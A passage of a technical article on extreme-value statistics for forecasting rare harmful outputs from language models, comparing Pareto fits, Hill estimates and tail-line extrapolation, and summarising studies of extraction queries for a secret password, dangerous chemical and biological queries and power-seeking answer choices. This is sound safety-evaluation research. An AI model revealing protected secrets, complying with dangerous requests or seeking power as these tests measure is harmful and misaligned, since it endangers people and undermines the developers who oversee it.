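P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. A Pareto tail with index a has ξ = 1/a. An exponential tail has ξ = 0, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and a negative ξ means that there is a largest possible value. If a share s of observations exceeds u, the fitted tail gives

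Q(p) ≈ u + (σ/ξ) × [(s/(1 − p))^ξ − 1].

Suppose that 10% of losses exceed $1 million and σ is $1 million. Then Q(0.999) is $5.6 million if ξ is 0, $19 million if ξ is 0.5 and $100 million if ξ is 1. With 20 losses above the threshold and a true ξ of 0.5, the large-sample 95% margin for ξ is about ±0.66, so the data could not reliably rule out any of these three values of ξ.

The Hill estimator is simpler because it assumes a pure Pareto tail above the threshold. The analyst takes the k largest observations, divides each by the next one down, X(n − k), and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The estimated tail index â is 1 divided by that average, and the quantile estimate is

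Q(p) ≈ X(n − k) × [k / (n(1 − p))]^(1/â).

For the 30 losses with k = 10, the threshold is 216, the average logarithm is 1.39 and the estimated index is 0.72. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean, although the lognormal distribution that generated the losses has a mean of 739. The table shows the resulting estimates in thousands of dollars, with the standard large-sample intervals.

| Quantile | True value | Estimate | 95% interval |
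|---|---|---|---|
| Q(0.95) | 2,680 | 3,010 | 590 to 15,400 |
| Q(0.99) | 10,500 | 28,000 | 1,400 to 576,000 |
| Q(0.999) | 48,300 | 689,000 | 4,600 to 102 million |

The estimate is close at Q(0.95), almost three times too high at Q(0.99) and 14 times too high at Q(0.999). The intervals contain the true values, but the one for Q(0.999) runs from $4.6 million to $102 billion. An analyst who correctly assumed a lognormal distribution would estimate Q(0.99) at about $11 million, with an interval from a quarter of that estimate to four times it. But 30 losses are too few to confirm that the distribution is lognormal.

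### How well the intervals cover

Lowering the threshold gives more observations to fit but includes some that do not follow the tail formula. *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models* (2026) reports that 95% Hill intervals for the tail index had coverage well below 95% when the tail approached the Pareto shape slowly, or when the analyst used more of the sample. Correcting for bias helped, except when the approach was slowest. Intervals for tail quantiles have the same problem. In simulations for *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022), the usual 95% intervals for Q(0.99) generally contained the true value less than 95% of the time, while intervals that allowed for departures from the Pareto shape had correct coverage for every distribution tested.

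Peng and Qi (2006), in *Confidence Regions for High Quantiles of a Heavy Tailed Distribution*, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 observations from each of six heavy-tailed distributions. They compared four kinds of 90% confidence interval, three of which assume a Pareto-like tail. The fourth, which makes no assumption about the tail, contained Q(0.99) only 76% of the time and Q(0.999) 60% of the time. For most thresholds, the other three were all more accurate.

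This comparison is partly unfair to distribution-free methods, because an exact interval from order statistics would have kept at least 90% coverage for Q(0.99). But the largest of 1,000 observations reaches Q(0.999) only 63% of the time, so no interval that ends at the largest observation could have had much better coverage for Q(0.999).

Peng and Qi proved that even under the tail assumption, the coverage error of their simplest interval can shrink as slowly as 1/(ln n)². At that rate, squaring the sample size, from 1,000 to a million, only cuts the error to a quarter. They also applied the intervals to 2,156 Danish fire losses, whose tail index earlier studies had put between 1 and 2, which implies a finite mean and infinite variance. Far fewer loss figures are available for AI incidents.

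Some results for small samples are encouraging. *Asymptotic theory for Bayesian inference and prediction* (2023) fitted a generalised Pareto tail to data from nine distributions, not including the lognormal, and found coverage close to 95% for Q(0.999), even with 155 observations, only 20 of them above the threshold. For some other distributions, coverage can be poor even in much larger samples. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) tested 95% intervals for expected shortfall among the worst 0.2% of outcomes. With 50,000 observations, coverage was close to 95% for most distributions but only 73% for one whose tail approached the generalised Pareto shape slowly.

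The bootstrap also performs poorly with heavy tails. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals for the probability of a rare event. The intervals worked well with normal data, but with data from a heavy-tailed Student t distribution, they covered the true probability far too rarely when there were fewer than 10 million observations.

An interval can also have good two-sided coverage but a bad upper limit. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) points out that an interval may miss too often on one side and too rarely on the other, so that the errors partly cancel. For safety decisions, the relevant error rate is that of the upper limit alone.

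A method that uses a tail fit can still have a guarantee, but only a conditional one. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces order statistics with a generalised Pareto fit when users want more confidence than the sample size allows. The paper proves that its prediction intervals are valid if the confidence interval for the fitted quantile is valid, and the validity of that confidence interval depends on the shape of the tail.

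### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

AI developers have an advantage over insurers because they can measure how close a query came to causing harm. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times out of 10,000, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal, but the request's elicitation probability is still 0.0001. Developers can rank and extrapolate these probabilities even when the evaluation contains no failures.

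Without extrapolation, an evaluation says little about much larger deployments. If a developer tests 900 queries and users then send 90,000 from the same source, the riskiest of all 90,900 will be among the users' queries 99% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to forecast its elicitation probability:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of the m evaluation queries.
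2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, the estimated share of queries that score at least as high is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of this share, and extend it to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of deployment queries.
5. Convert the score at that point back into a probability.

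The line is straight if −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that, on the line, the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10^(−6) and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10^(−4). The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives 2.67 and then 1.78, so the forecasts are 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

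The method assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-type tail. Jones and colleagues support this assumption by analogy with the regular pattern in which language models' prediction errors fall as training increases. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but evidence for it has to come from tests.

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which takes much less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The alternative method fitted a lognormal distribution to −ln p using all the evaluation queries. The table gives typical errors as factors, so 47 means a forecast was typically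 47 times too high or too low.

| | Line through the ten highest scores | Lognormal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error, riskiest query | 47 | 235 |
| Forecasts that were too low, riskiest query | 34% | 72% |
| Typical error, share of queries above a risk threshold | 6 | 4,500 |

The lognormal fit did worse because the bulk of the queries determined its shape. Across all settings, 72% of the line's forecasts of the riskiest query were within a factor of ten. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were.

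Most forecasts were useful, but a minority were badly wrong. Although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the typical error was 47. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average.

The method estimates the level that one query in n exceeds. The largest of n independent draws exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even exact estimates of the level would give forecasts that are too low in 63% of cases. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, which means that the method tended to overestimate. A developer who wants 95% confidence that no deployment query exceeds the forecast should estimate the level that about one query in 20n exceeds, which requires extrapolating 20 times further.

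Jones and colleagues also ran smaller tests closer to real use. They sampled full answers from one model 100 to 500 times per query and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability of producing such an answer were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, and forecasts of whether that probability would exceed one half were right 75% of the time. In another test, they varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and measured how often it answered multiple-choice questions with options such as seeking power. The forecasts missed the highest probability by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal fit.

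In Jones and colleagues' data, the risks from individual queries could add up to a high overall risk even though no single query was likely to produce harm.

Jones and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their forecasts and list uncertainty estimates as future work. They also assumed in their tests that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt. Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used weighted sampling to estimate the probability of rare harm for a single prompt with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) computed proven lower bounds on that probability, also for a single prompt.

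### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why such forecasts fail by splitting the error for the riskiest deployment query into three main parts.

The first is sampling noise. Even if the tail is straight, ten random scores do not determine the line exactly. Apart from its scale, this noise has the same distribution for every model, so changing the model's tail shape cannot remove it. With ten scores it tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the overestimates Jones and colleagues observed.

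Schwarzer and Niekum calculated the noise in the forecast for 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries. On average, the forecast for 891 queries is so high that it would be right for about 2,400. The typical error is as large as the change in score from increasing the number of queries 25-fold, but the forecast extrapolates only 20-fold. Better estimates of how rare each score is can remove the average bias but not most of the noise.

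The second part is curvature. If the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, the true scores rise more slowly than the line and the forecast is too high. If it is heavier, the forecast is too low.

The third part arises when the evaluation set lacks a rare, risky kind of prompt. Suppose that one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. An evaluation of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of ten billion contains about 100. The line then describes only the common prompts and can be far too low. Adding more scores to the fit or replacing the line with a generalised Pareto tail does not help, because neither adds information about the missing prompts.

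This kind of failure also occurs with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on 85,601 prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. The risk was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the actual risk was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

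These results are a serious warning, but they do not show that such forecasts are usually too low. Each factor comes from the least favourable deployment size, and the forecasts used 44 prompts, less than half the size of Jones and colleagues' smallest evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum also tested five other scores on WildChat data, including reply length and a toxicity rating. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, the average forecast was too high for four of the five. A developer still can't assume that the method errs on the safe side.

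### Training a model to fail predictably

Since the shape of the tail is a property of the model, Schwarzer and Niekum proposed changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks at random into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to reduce the error in forecasting from the evaluation set to the deployment.

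In the main language-model test, the model must keep a password secret, and each query tries to extract it. The original forecasts were too low because the evaluation set usually lacked a rare kind of query. On passwords not used in training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell about eightfold. Training the model only to lower its risk, or correcting the forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

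The advantage was less clear in a simulated maze with rare traps. The method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while training for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecasts afterwards raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Forecasts can become more accurate while behaviour becomes less safe. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked the parts of each update that would raise a risk score. With this restriction, training lowered the highest risk about as much as direct risk reduction did.

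In their first runs on toxic prompts, the researchers damaged the models so badly that most replies to ordinary prompts consisted of asterisks. They do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A version that limits changes to the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, or the error by a factor of 1.8, and the models still answered normally. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 sets of prompts held back for testing.

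Training the method requires risk scores for deployment-sized sets of tasks, so it is most useful when a developer will later make many forecasts from small samples. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on kinds of task that also appeared in training. It can make a known rare risk easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it helps forecast risk from a kind of query that nobody thought to include.

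### Compared with exact bounds

The table compares the methods for a developer who has the elicitation probabilities of 900 independent queries.

| | Exact bound | Generalised Pareto or Hill fit | Line through the ten highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the tail | None | Follows a Pareto-type formula above the threshold | Is straight on the transformed scale |
| Furthest reach with 900 queries | Q(0.9967), or one query in 300 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, tested up to about a thousandfold |
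| Result | Upper bound with 95% confidence | Estimate with an approximate interval | Estimate without an interval |
| Main failure | No finite bound further out | Coverage too low if the shape is wrong | Forecast far too low if a risky kind of query is missing |

An exact 95% upper bound on the level that one query in 90,000 exceeds would require about 270,000 queries. The forecast uses 900, so it relies on assumptions about the tail. Tests on past data can support those assumptions, but 900 queries contain almost no direct evidence about events that rare.

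All three methods also assume that future queries come from the same source as the tested ones, but a small violation can affect the other two methods much more than the exact bound. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount far enough into the tail. Suppose deployment adds a new kind of query that makes up two in every 90,000. This barely changes Q(0.9967), so the exact bound remains almost as reliable as before. But the new kind will probably appear among 90,000 queries, and if it is risky enough, it will determine the worst outcome, which is what the other two methods forecast.
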